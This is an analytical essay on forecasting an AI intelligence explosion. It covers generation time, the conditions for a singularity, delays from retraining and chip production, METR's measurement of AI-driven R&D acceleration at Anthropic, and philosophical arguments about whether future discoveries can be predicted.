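AI improvements arrive in rounds. Before a new idea can speed up research, a company has to test it, train a model that uses it and deploy that model. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, a term from biology and nuclear physics for the average time between one birth, infection or fission and those it causes. The growth equation has no such delay, because it assumes continuous progress in which every discovery immediately adds to the research labour that produces the next one. Ord argues that most models of an intelligence explosion leave out the generation time, although it largely determines how the explosion unfolds.

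### Generation time and doubling time

A doubling time depends both on how long a round takes and on how much the round achieves. If Tₙ is the length of round n and Aₙ is capability at the end of it, the doubling time is

Dₙ = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ / Aₙ₋₁)

A one-month round that doubles capability and a two-month round that quadruples it both give a doubling time of one month.

The difference matters most when growth speeds up. Suppose every round takes three months, and the first multiplies capability by 2, the second by 4, the third by 8 and so on. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks, then to one month, and keeps falling towards zero. Capability grows about a thousandfold in the first year and 69 billion-fold in the first two, but it never becomes infinite, because there are only four rounds a year and each multiplies it by a finite amount. Someone who tracked only the doubling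 time might wrongly expect a singularity.

This growth is faster than any exponential. In the continuous equation, such growth occurred without a singularity only in narrow exceptions, such as when researchers learn a little from one another. When rounds have a fixed length, it is the normal result of increasing returns. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also treats the two kinds of growth separately.

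### What a singularity requires

Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

ΣTₙ converges, and ΣΔAₙ diverges to infinity

Here ΔAₙ is the gain from round n. The first condition means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord names this condition after Zeno, the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps. The second condition means that the total gain eventually exceeds any given amount.

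If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so their finite gains add up to a finite total. If the second fails, capability stays below some ceiling however many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date and take capability past every finite level.

Rounds can keep getting shorter and still fail the first condition. Suppose the first takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month, and so on. A thousand rounds take about seven and a half months and about 91,000 take a year, but the total time grows without limit. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 months instead of 1/n, all the rounds together take just over 100 months. The two schedules differ by only about a week after the first thousand rounds, but the second allows a singularity and the first doesn't.

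Whether a singularity occurs depends mainly on how quickly the rounds shorten, which the continuous equation doesn't show. Larger gains can't compensate for rounds that shorten too slowly. In Ord's example, the slower schedule has no singularity even if each round multiplies capability A by 2^A, while the faster schedule has one even if round n adds only 1/n to capability.

The result also avoids part of Chalmers's problem with scales of intelligence, because if a quantity reaches infinity, so does its logarithm. But some measures are still misleading. For example, a system's average time between failures becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, but this is little evidence of its ability at anything else. Ord thinks METR's time horizon has a similar weakness.

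### A minimum length for each round

If no round can be shorter than some fixed time, ΣTₙ is infinite and there is no singularity. Ord considers such a minimum very likely. Suppose the minimum is 3 months in the toy series that starts with a two-year doubling and halves the time with each round. Ten doublings then take 24 + 12 + 6 + 7 × 3 = 63 months, instead of about 48 without the minimum, and twenty take 93 months instead of about 48.

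| Shortest possible round | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 48 months | 48 months | 48 months |
| 1 month | 52 months | 62 months | 82 months |
| 3 months | 63 months | 93 months | 153 months |
| 6 months | 84 months | 144 months | 264 months |

For ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, the longest time in the table is less than twice the shortest. For forty doublings, roughly the number Forethought estimates software could achieve, the longest time is more than five times the shortest. A forecaster who doesn't know the floor can therefore estimate how long the early part of an explosion would take much more precisely than how long the whole would take.

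The early data also don't show the floor. Someone who extended the series from the first four doublings would expect a singularity three months later, but with a three-month floor, only one more doubling would happen in that time.

The doubling time can fall below the minimum generation time, because later rounds may achieve more. If every round after the fourth brought two doublings instead of one, twenty doublings would take 69 months rather than 93.

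Ord finds it plausible that each round would keep multiplying capability by about the same factor. In that case, an explosion would begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research. As AI took over the work, the rounds would shorten and growth would be faster than exponential. Once the rounds reached their minimum length, growth would become exponential again, at a much higher rate, then level off as capability approached its limits.

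### The effect of a fixed delay

Li and colleagues add a delay to the continuous equation. They assume that a discovery increases the AI research workforce only after a fixed time, but immediately makes the remaining discoveries harder to find. They prove that any delay, however short, prevents a singularity in their model. If the delay is three months and the returns ratio r is 1.386, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system that had become 100 times as capable would then be 10,000 times as capable after 6.4 months, and 100 million times as capable after another 6.4 months.

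The delay matters well before capability gets that high. Solving their equation numerically, with capability initially doubling every 4.5 months, gives roughly these times:

| Gain in capability | No delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10 months | 16 months |
| Thousandfold | 16 months | 33 months |
| Millionfold | 17 months | 43 months |

A three-month delay makes the thousandfold gain take about 17 months longer, because each improvement can contribute to the next only after the delay. The result depends on the delay applying to all the feedback. Li and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't cover a system in which some improvements take effect at once.

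### How long real rounds take

The shortest rounds of improvement change the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, and Ord estimates that these can take seconds. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The table adds estimates that Forethought published in March 2025.

| What AI improves | Approximate time for one round |
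|---|---|
| Instructions and tools for an existing model | seconds to a day |
| An existing model, through fine-tuning (short extra training) | days to months |
| A leading model trained from scratch | 3 months for the training run |
| Chip designs | weeks to start production, about 12 months to match the existing stock |
| The number of chip factories | years |

The 12-month figure comes from Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about once a year. Forethought used this as a rough measure of how long the industry needs to produce as many chips as it has already made. A company could get enough new chips for one large training run sooner by giving that run a larger share of the new supply.

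A shorter round needs to achieve much less to produce the same yearly growth. To double capability in a year, daily rounds have to improve it by only 0.2 per cent each, while three-month rounds have to improve it by 19 per cent. However, the shortest rounds change only a small part of an AI system. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its own tools to make some progress and then stall, because the underlying model stays the same.

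Forethought thinks quick improvements are more likely. It cites estimates that selected techniques applied after training improved AI as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute would have. That is two to five doublings, so at one doubling a day, AI would improve that much within a week. AI might then find better techniques, but Forethought expects diminishing returns, after which the time needed to train new models would limit progress.

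### Three kinds of explosion

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by how much of the AI industry has to take part. Each kind in the table also includes the improvements from the one above it. The last column gives Forethought's estimate of the chance that progress would accelerate once AI did all the relevant work, ignoring obstacles such as regulation.

| Kind of explosion | What AI has to improve | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
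|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only | algorithms, data and training methods | about 3 months to train a model | about 50% |
| Chip technology | also the design of chips and the technology for making them | many months to produce new chips | about 75% |
| Whole industrial base | also mines, factories and the robots that run them | years to build factories | about 90% |

The intelligence explosions most likely to sustain themselves are also the slowest to start. If software improvements alone are too weak to sustain one, better chips may make up the difference, but then each round has to wait for new chips. Hardware might eventually keep the process going, as people often reply to doubts about a software-only explosion, but that supports a forecast of many years rather than months.

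Each round of improvement takes at least as long as its slowest necessary step. Suppose a round consists of three months of software work followed by 12 months of producing new chips. If AI made the software work instantaneous, the round would shrink only from 15 months to 12. But if better software also helps on the old chips, software rounds can continue every three months while the new chips are being produced, and chip production becomes necessary only when the software improvements run out.

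Forethought doubts that an intelligence explosion would have to be as slow as its slowest part, because AI would automate the quick rounds of improvement first, and the resulting progress could shorten the slow ones. In Forethought's "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the improved AI then speeds up chip development and factory building before software progress slows noticeably.

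It is very uncertain how much physical production could speed up. Forethought points out that a fruit fly population can double in days, which also doubles the total computing done by the flies' brains. Artificial factories might double as fast or faster, although general-purpose chips may take longer to make than a fly's brain. The comparison shows that the laws of nature don't require doubling to take years, but it gives little reason to expect chip factories to double in days during an actual intelligence explosion.

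### Time to retrain

The training run is the most important delay in a software-only explosion. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, treat it as one of two main obstacles, along with the shortage of computing power for experiments. Their main solution is to use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a company can cut a run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

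If each training run is shorter than the last by a constant proportion, the total time is finite, however many runs there are. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75 per cent as long as the one before, all the runs together take eight months. At 90 per cent, they take 20 months. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

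Their sums fit infinitely many runs into a finite time only because the runs shrink towards zero length. Ord expects the runs to reach a minimum length. If no run can be shorter than a week, the first 20 runs in the 75 per cent case take about ten months instead of eight. Even a minimum this short rules out a singularity, but it hardly changes how long a moderate number of runs takes.

Davidson estimated the delay in more detail in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He estimated very roughly that software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. Training must also take half as long to keep up, which takes one more doubling. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings rather than five, a delay of about 20 per cent. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number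 to two.

In the growth equation, the feedback exponent ε is 1 divided by this number of doublings. Adding one doubling delays the singularity by 1/g, where g is the initial growth rate. If capability initially doubles every 4.5 months, the delay is 6.5 months, whatever the value of ε. A 17-month explosion would then take 23 months, and a 65-month explosion would take 71.

Davidson also built a simple simulation in which AI takes over all the research at once, while training still takes a long time. In it, a company spends half its computing power on research and half on continually retraining its model. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite.

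| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion last two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20 per cent longer in the first calculation. The results differ because the first calculation assumes that companies shortened their training runs before full automation, as research gradually sped up. The simulation assumes that they didn't, so the first long run delays later progress. An explosion that started suddenly would therefore be slower in its next stage.

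Davidson and Houlden used the same rule of one extra doubling in their larger simulation for Forethought, where retraining made almost no difference. When progress slows, the rule also lets companies train for longer and get better models, which makes the slowdown gentler. Their result is weak evidence that retraining is unimportant, because the rule lets training become as short as necessary.

That may be impossible, because shorter runs require a company to spread the work across many chips at once, and Davidson acknowledges that retraining could cause a much longer delay if this doesn't work well enough. But companies choose the length of a run by weighing costs against the value of finishing early. In an explosion, a model would soon be out of date, so they would have good reason to finish sooner. They could also rely more on fine-tuning, modify existing models directly, or find a kind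 of AI that doesn't need long training runs. Nobody knows whether these methods could sustain rapid progress for long.

Data could cause a further delay. One objection to a fast explosion is that AI would need millions of examples of how people do every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought doubted that such problems would stop progress from accelerating, but in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, it accepts that data would slow an explosion down. Companies now improve their data partly by paying human experts, and once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to produce better data by itself.

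### Rapid progress without a singularity

A minimum generation time rules out infinite progress, but progress can still become dangerously fast. Ord gives the example of AI that simply speeds up research tenfold. Each year would then bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade, although the growth curve would keep the same shape.

Progress could speed up greatly even if each round of improvement took at least as long as a present-day training run. In 2025, Forethought estimated that a company's leading models came out one to two years apart. If AI cut an 18-month gap to the three months that training takes, and each new model was still as large an improvement as before, ten years of progress would take 20 months. With a minimum of one week per round, it would take about seven weeks. Neither case produces a singularity, and Ord's theorem gives no basis for choosing between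 the two minimums.

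## Whether acceleration can be detected while it is happening

Each month of data from an intelligence explosion should improve forecasts of how long it will last, but two studies suggest that the data would help less, and later, than one might expect. Li and colleagues calculated the improvement in a simple mathematical model, and METR tried to measure acceleration inside a company.

### When discoveries arrive at random

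In the growth equation, capability rises smoothly. Li and colleagues replace the smooth rise with separate improvements, called ideas, that arrive at random times. Each idea raises capability by the same fraction h. Ideas arrive at an average rate proportional to capability raised to the power ε, the feedback exponent, so each idea shortens the average wait for the next one.

Suppose each idea doubles capability, ε is 0.39 and the first idea takes 4.5 months on average. The second then takes 3.4 months on average, the third 2.6, and so on, and the infinite series of waits adds up to 19 months on average. But any single wait can be much shorter or longer than its average. The first idea has about a 10% chance of coming within two weeks and about a 10% chance of taking more than ten months.

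In this model, a singularity occurs if and only if the returns ratio r is above 1, regardless of chance. But chance turns the single end date into a distribution, whose width depends on how large the ideas are. All rows in the table have the same ε and initial growth rate.

| Size of each idea | Average time to the singularity | 90% range | Chance that it comes within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | practically none |
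| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Good and bad luck cancel out when progress consists of many small ideas, but if it depends on a few breakthroughs, a long wait for one can delay everything. Nobody knows which row is closest to AI research, and there is no obvious way to measure the size of an idea from data. The ranges also understate the uncertainty. Li and colleagues prove that, for the same average time to the singularity, the end date is less predictable when ideas vary in size than when they are all equal.

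As the end approaches, the forecast becomes more precise in months but not as a proportion of the time left, because after any number of ideas, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. With ideas that double capability, the time left is on average 4.2 times the current average wait for a doubling, and the 90 per cent range is 2.1 to 7.1 times that wait. When the wait is 4.5 months, the range is 10 to 32 months. When the wait has fallen to one month, the range is two to seven months, and the top is still 3.3 times the bottom.

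The forecast end date also moves in a way that would confuse anyone following it. It slips one day later for each day without a new idea, then suddenly moves earlier when an idea arrives. If the first doubling takes three months, the forecast slips from month 19 to month 22 and then drops to month 17.5.

Li and colleagues calculate that a response that takes 12 months must begin while the average doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time. In the example, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so it is already too late for that level of confidence.

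All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the exponent ε exactly. Uncertainty about ε widens the range much further. More data could narrow that uncertainty, but it would not reveal when the next idea will come.

### How soon an ideal observer could tell

An observer also has to find out whether progress is accelerating at all. Li and colleagues give their imaginary observer every advantage. It sees each idea as it arrives and knows how often ideas arrived at the start. It also knows that there are only two possibilities: either the rate has stayed constant, or it has been rising by a known factor with every idea. The question is how many ideas, n, the observer has to see before it can decide with a small chance of error in either direction. For small ideas the answer is approximately

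n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ = ε ln(1 + h)

Here ℓ is how much each idea raises the logarithm of the arrival rate, and z depends on the error allowed. For a 5 per cent error, z is 1.645.

The exponent is two thirds because of how evidence accumulates. After k ideas, the logarithm of the rate has risen by kℓ, and the next wait adds evidence proportional to (kℓ)². The total over n ideas is therefore roughly proportional to ℓ²n³. The observer can decide when this total reaches a fixed level, so if ℓ is an eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many ideas.

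If ε is 0.39 and each idea raises capability by 10 per cent, ℓ is 0.037 and the formula gives about 29 ideas, compared with 30 from the exact calculation. After 30 ideas, capability has risen 17-fold and ideas arrive three times as fast as at the start.

| Size of each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Pace by then, compared with the start | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
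| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 89 times | 0.3 months |

The observer detects the acceleration with about 60 per cent of the expected time still ahead if progress comes in 1 per cent steps, but with little more than a week left if it comes in tenfold leaps. An explosion made of breakthroughs is therefore the hardest kind to recognise in time, as well as the hardest to date in advance.

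### Why real observers do worse

A real observer doesn't know the original rate precisely and has to estimate it from the same data. Li and colleagues expect this to require about 1.6 times as many ideas, but they haven't proved it. For ideas of 10 per cent, that means about 48 instead of 30. The decision would then come after roughly 14 months, with less than three months left.

Not knowing the strength of the acceleration is a bigger problem, because a weak enough acceleration looks just like a steady rate. No fixed number of ideas is enough to detect every acceleration, so the observer has to choose the smallest one worth detecting and accept that they may miss anything weaker. They also have to guess when the acceleration began, since the formula assumes it began with the first recorded idea. If they test again after every new idea, each test adds a chance of a false alarm that the 5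 per cent error rate doesn't account for.

More fundamentally, nobody outside a company sees the ideas, and people inside may not agree on what counts as one. Outsiders see new models every few months, each combining many improvements, and grouping the ideas this way can only lose information.

Counting published results isn't a good way to detect acceleration. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had written. They formed 372 families of related results, and a day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Someone counting ideas could have recorded 722, 719 or 372, and none of these numbers measures how much the results would help AI research.

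OpenAI's figures on its own research have the same weakness. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, the company's AI agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher. This ratio measures how much AI the researchers use, so it would rise if the agents became more useful, but also if OpenAI had more chips to run them on.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR had much better access than an ordinary outsider. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, for a combined time equal to two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

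The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. That range is sensibly wider than the statistical interval, which covers only the scatter of the scores and not the choice of what to measure.

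The Indian Express reports that METR was confident Anthropic had not started to increase its training compute more quickly, which would be the obvious alternative explanation. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and would alone have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other causes probably played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

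Outsiders can check very little of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make the study harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence that the details are commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to speed up too.

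That is a reasonable defence, but the redactions remove the evidence that a forecast of the duration most needs. METR said it saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. The analysis behind that conclusion is redacted, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers can't tell which bottlenecks METR looked for or how hard each would be to detect.

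### Is the speed-up real?

The figure of 1.9 depends on the period and the models that METR compared. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' are.

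If the first explanation is right, part of the speed-up is not real. For example, if Anthropic's true rate of progress before October 2025 was about a third higher than the scores suggest, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4. If the second explanation is right, Anthropic's scores may be a better guide to real capability than everyone else's. The public evidence doesn't settle which is correct.

The index also covers mainly work that a computer or another AI system can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani) reports that METR acknowledges it may be overstating the acceleration for this reason. AI may not be improving twice as fast at messier work. Research depends heavily on such work, including deciding which experiment is worth running, so the feedback loop could be much weaker than a doubled pace on the index suggests.

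Self-reports are the weakest evidence. The twelvefold gain in productivity that Anthropic employees reported was roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In spring 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks, and allowed AI tools on a random selection of the tasks. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that the programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is weak evidence about whether today's tools help, but it does show that asking people is a poor way to find out.

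In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their presentation, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers.

Records of what employees produce don't rely on their own estimates, but they also need interpretation. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, and each implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that code is no more verbose than before and that each line is worth as much, which is doubtful when AI writes most of the lines. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

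A controlled experiment, in which the same researchers work with and without AI, would be much more convincing. The Decoder reports that METR considers such an experiment hard to organise but extremely informative. A company that believes AI makes its staff several times as productive would expect to lose a lot of work by taking AI away from some of them.

None of these objections accounts for the whole result. The benchmark scores don't depend on what employees believe, and even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is slightly above 1. Anthropic has probably been improving its models faster than before on tasks that are easy to grade. It is uncertain how much faster, and even less certain how much of the change is due to AI.

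### Public models and the companies' own figures

Anyone without METR's access has to rely on public models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the compilers of the Epoch Capabilities Index believe a faster trend began in early 2024. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the speed-up it found at Anthropic comes on top of an earlier one.

Epoch AI, which compiles the index, tested four measures of progress for acceleration since 2023. Three showed strong evidence of it: the index itself, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described the progress best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several upward curves fitted any single measure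 about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The difference matters to forecasters because two straight lines mean that a new kind of model raised the pace once, while an upward curve means that the pace is still rising. Epoch AI's data show fairly clearly that progress sped up, but much less clearly whether it is still speeding up.

Public data are also out of date. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so the best evidence of acceleration was in models that outsiders couldn't test. If an intelligence explosion had only a few months left to run, this delay could use up most of the warning time.

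Companies' reports about themselves don't settle how much AI is accelerating their work. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI below twofold. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public report had, on the whole, understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

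Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. That figure is compatible with both the August statement and METR's later estimate.

McCandlish said in early November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including how its progress compares with the thresholds in its safety policy. If that analysis includes some of the evidence missing from METR's report, outsiders could check METR's conclusions for the first time. OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. That is a target date for one system, and the rate of progress before or after it can't be estimated from the date alone.

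### Why one speed-up doesn't fix the exponent

Many people shortened their forecasts after METR's report. The figure of 1.9 is an average over about a year, and very different histories have the same average, so the doubling can't simply be extended into the future. The table compares three such histories, with pace given as a multiple of the old rate, on the assumption that the index rises in step with the logarithm of capability.

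| How the pace changed during the year | Average pace, first six months | Average pace, last six months | What happens next if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| It jumped at once and then stayed constant | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 years' worth of progress in the next year |
| It rose by the same amount every month | 1.45 | 2.35 | 3.7 years' worth of progress in the next year |
| It followed the growth equation with a fixed, positive ε | 1.26 | 2.54 | a singularity in less than four months |

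If capability was doubling every 4.5 months at the start of the year, the last row requires an ε of about 0.4. That is close to the 0.39 that Li and colleagues use as an illustration, so the row isn't a wild assumption within the model. The same calculation puts the singularity about nine months away if the average is 1.5, the low end of METR's interval, and about one month away if it is 2.8, the high end.

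Better data could rule out the first history fairly easily, because its pace doesn't change between the two halves of the year. The other two are much harder to tell apart, because their average paces in the last six months differ by only about 8 per cent, while the upper bound of METR's interval for the whole year is nearly twice the lower bound. The faster process would be almost over by the time the difference was obvious.

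Even a perfect record of the pace would not be enough to estimate ε, because the growth equation describes a company in which AI does all the research with a fixed stock of chips. At Anthropic, people still direct the work and have been handing more of it to AI. Each task they hand over can raise the pace, even if ε is negative. Once AI does all of the work, that source of acceleration disappears, and the pace depends on whether better software outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The acceleration measured now could therefore fade just as full automation arrives.

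The opposite could also happen if the tasks people still do are holding back a strong feedback loop. In either case, one would expect to see the pace double during partial automation.

Growth in computing power makes the inference harder still. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it did not find that compute had stopped growing. A software-only explosion would have to continue without any growth in compute. To estimate ε from a company's records, researchers would need to compare the pace of progress at several levels of capability while the number of chips and the share of work done by AI stayed the same, but Anthropic's capability, computing power and use of AI were all rising together.

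## Whether future discoveries can be predicted at all

Even a perfect measurement of the feedback loop would describe research based on current ideas, but an intelligence explosion would bring many new ones. Some philosophers argue that nobody can predict discoveries. If they are right, and if this applies to the timing of discoveries as well as their content, there is no basis for estimating how long the explosion would take.

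### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which scholars can work out its future course. The preface contains a short refutation, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
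2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism aims at such a theory, so it collapses.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was outgrowing its resources. Malthus used the best knowledge of his day, but he couldn't know what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births.

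The second step is decisive, and Popper thought it almost self-evident because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest gives the example of the internet. Anyone who clearly understood in 1957 how the internet would work would already have had that knowledge, so it would not have been a future discovery.

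Popper admitted that this is not a proof. He published one in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine that tries to predict its own answer has to compute that answer, so it can't finish the prediction first. Popper applied the same reasoning to whole societies of predictors. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty.

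However, a machine that can't predict its results may still be able to predict when it will have them. A computer that calculates the digits of pi in order can't give the billionth digit before calculating it, but its speed so far shows roughly when it will get there. "The growth of knowledge" can mean what people will learn or how fast they will learn it, and Popper's argument establishes only that nobody can predict what they will learn.

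McDonough traces the second step to Popper's view that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, too disorderly for confident long-range prediction. On this reading, an economist might predict the effect of a tax cut over a few years but not over fifty. This reading is plausible, but it makes predictability a matter of degree. Popper claimed to have "strictly logical reasons", which would apply equally to predictions about next year.

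Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. He claimed to rule out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may affect the outcome. His argument therefore exempts much of economics but still applies to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, which would consist almost entirely of new knowledge.

Popper also argued, in a passage Farnam Street quotes, that we can't predict the course of a one-time process just by observing it. Someone who watches a single caterpillar, however carefully, won't learn that it will turn into a butterfly. An entomologist can predict the change because other caterpillars have gone through it, but nobody has observed a previous intelligence explosion. The comparison is a little too pessimistic, because parts of the process, such as training runs and the building of chip factories, have happened many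 times. But AI has never done all the research, and that part would determine how quickly progress speeds up.

### MacIntyre's wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre attended Popper's lectures as a student, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, and he made a similar argument in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. Asked what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody else is going to. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to say what the concept is, and saying what it is amounts to inventing it.

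MacIntyre's wheel example works because having the idea of a wheel is most of inventing one. But a forecaster can also describe an invention by what it does. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that someone would find a way to move heavy loads with half the effort, without thinking of the wheel himself. Forecasts of AI progress usually describe inventions in this way. A forecaster can predict that software will become twice as efficient without knowing how, so MacIntyre's argument doesn't rule out such predictions.

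But describing what an invention would do doesn't show whether it is possible. A machine that runs for ever without fuel is just as easy to describe as a better way to move loads. A forecaster who doesn't know how an invention would work therefore needs some other reason to expect it, usually that researchers have repeatedly made similar improvements.

### Predicting the rate without the content

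The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, agrees that forecasts of technology are notoriously unreliable, but he considers it misguided to give up on prediction altogether. One reason not to is that rates can be predictable even when individual events are not. A life insurer with 100,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of dying this year, can't tell which of them will die, but it can expect about 1,000 deaths, and in 19 years out of 20 the number will be between about 940 and 1,060. The steady fall in the cost of transistors was predictable in a similar way, although nobody could have named the inventions behind it in advance.

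The insurer's method works because it has many customers and their deaths are nearly independent. If deaths clustered even slightly, as in an epidemic, its forecasts would be much worse. A correlation of just 0.001 between any two customers' deaths would raise the typical error from about 31 deaths to about 316. Discoveries are often correlated because one idea makes many others possible. The correlation could be even stronger in an intelligence explosion, since if one copy of an AI system can't solve a problem, all the other copies may well fail too.

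Li and colleagues found that the method also fails for an accelerating process when only a few events matter. The same is true at a steady pace. Suppose a goal requires a fixed number of discoveries, each arriving at random after the last, and together they take ten years on average. The typical error is then ten years divided by the square root of the number of discoveries.

| Discoveries needed | Typical error | 90 per cent range for the total time |
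|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 year | 8.4 to 11.7 years |
| 10 | 3.2 years | 5.4 to 15.7 years |
| 4 | 5 years | 3.4 to 19.4 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 6 months to 30 years |

A forecast of how long 100 discoveries will take is useful even though the forecaster can't describe any of them, but the range for a single discovery is so wide that it barely distinguishes months from decades. These ranges assume that the average rate of discovery is known and constant, so they are the narrowest a forecaster could expect. To use the table, a forecaster would also have to know how many discoveries are needed, which is often clear only afterwards.

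It is also hard to know how long a rate will last. The Hudson Institute, a research organisation with a long history of forecasting, describes two opposite biases: some analysts nearly always expect a trend to level off too early, while others assume it will continue almost indefinitely. The first group likes to compare a trend to the height of a growing boy, which nobody would extrapolate for long. But that comparison works only because everyone knows roughly how tall adults are, and no one knows the level at which AI will stop improving.

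The philosopher Nicholas Rescher tried to explain why prediction succeeds in some fields and fails in others. In *Predicting the Future*, he argues that much of what people would like to know in advance can't be predicted, but a vast amount can, especially in applied fields such as medicine, meteorology and engineering. In his other work on the future of science, he argues that people may be able to predict that science will solve a problem but not how, and that the most important innovations are the hardest to foresee.

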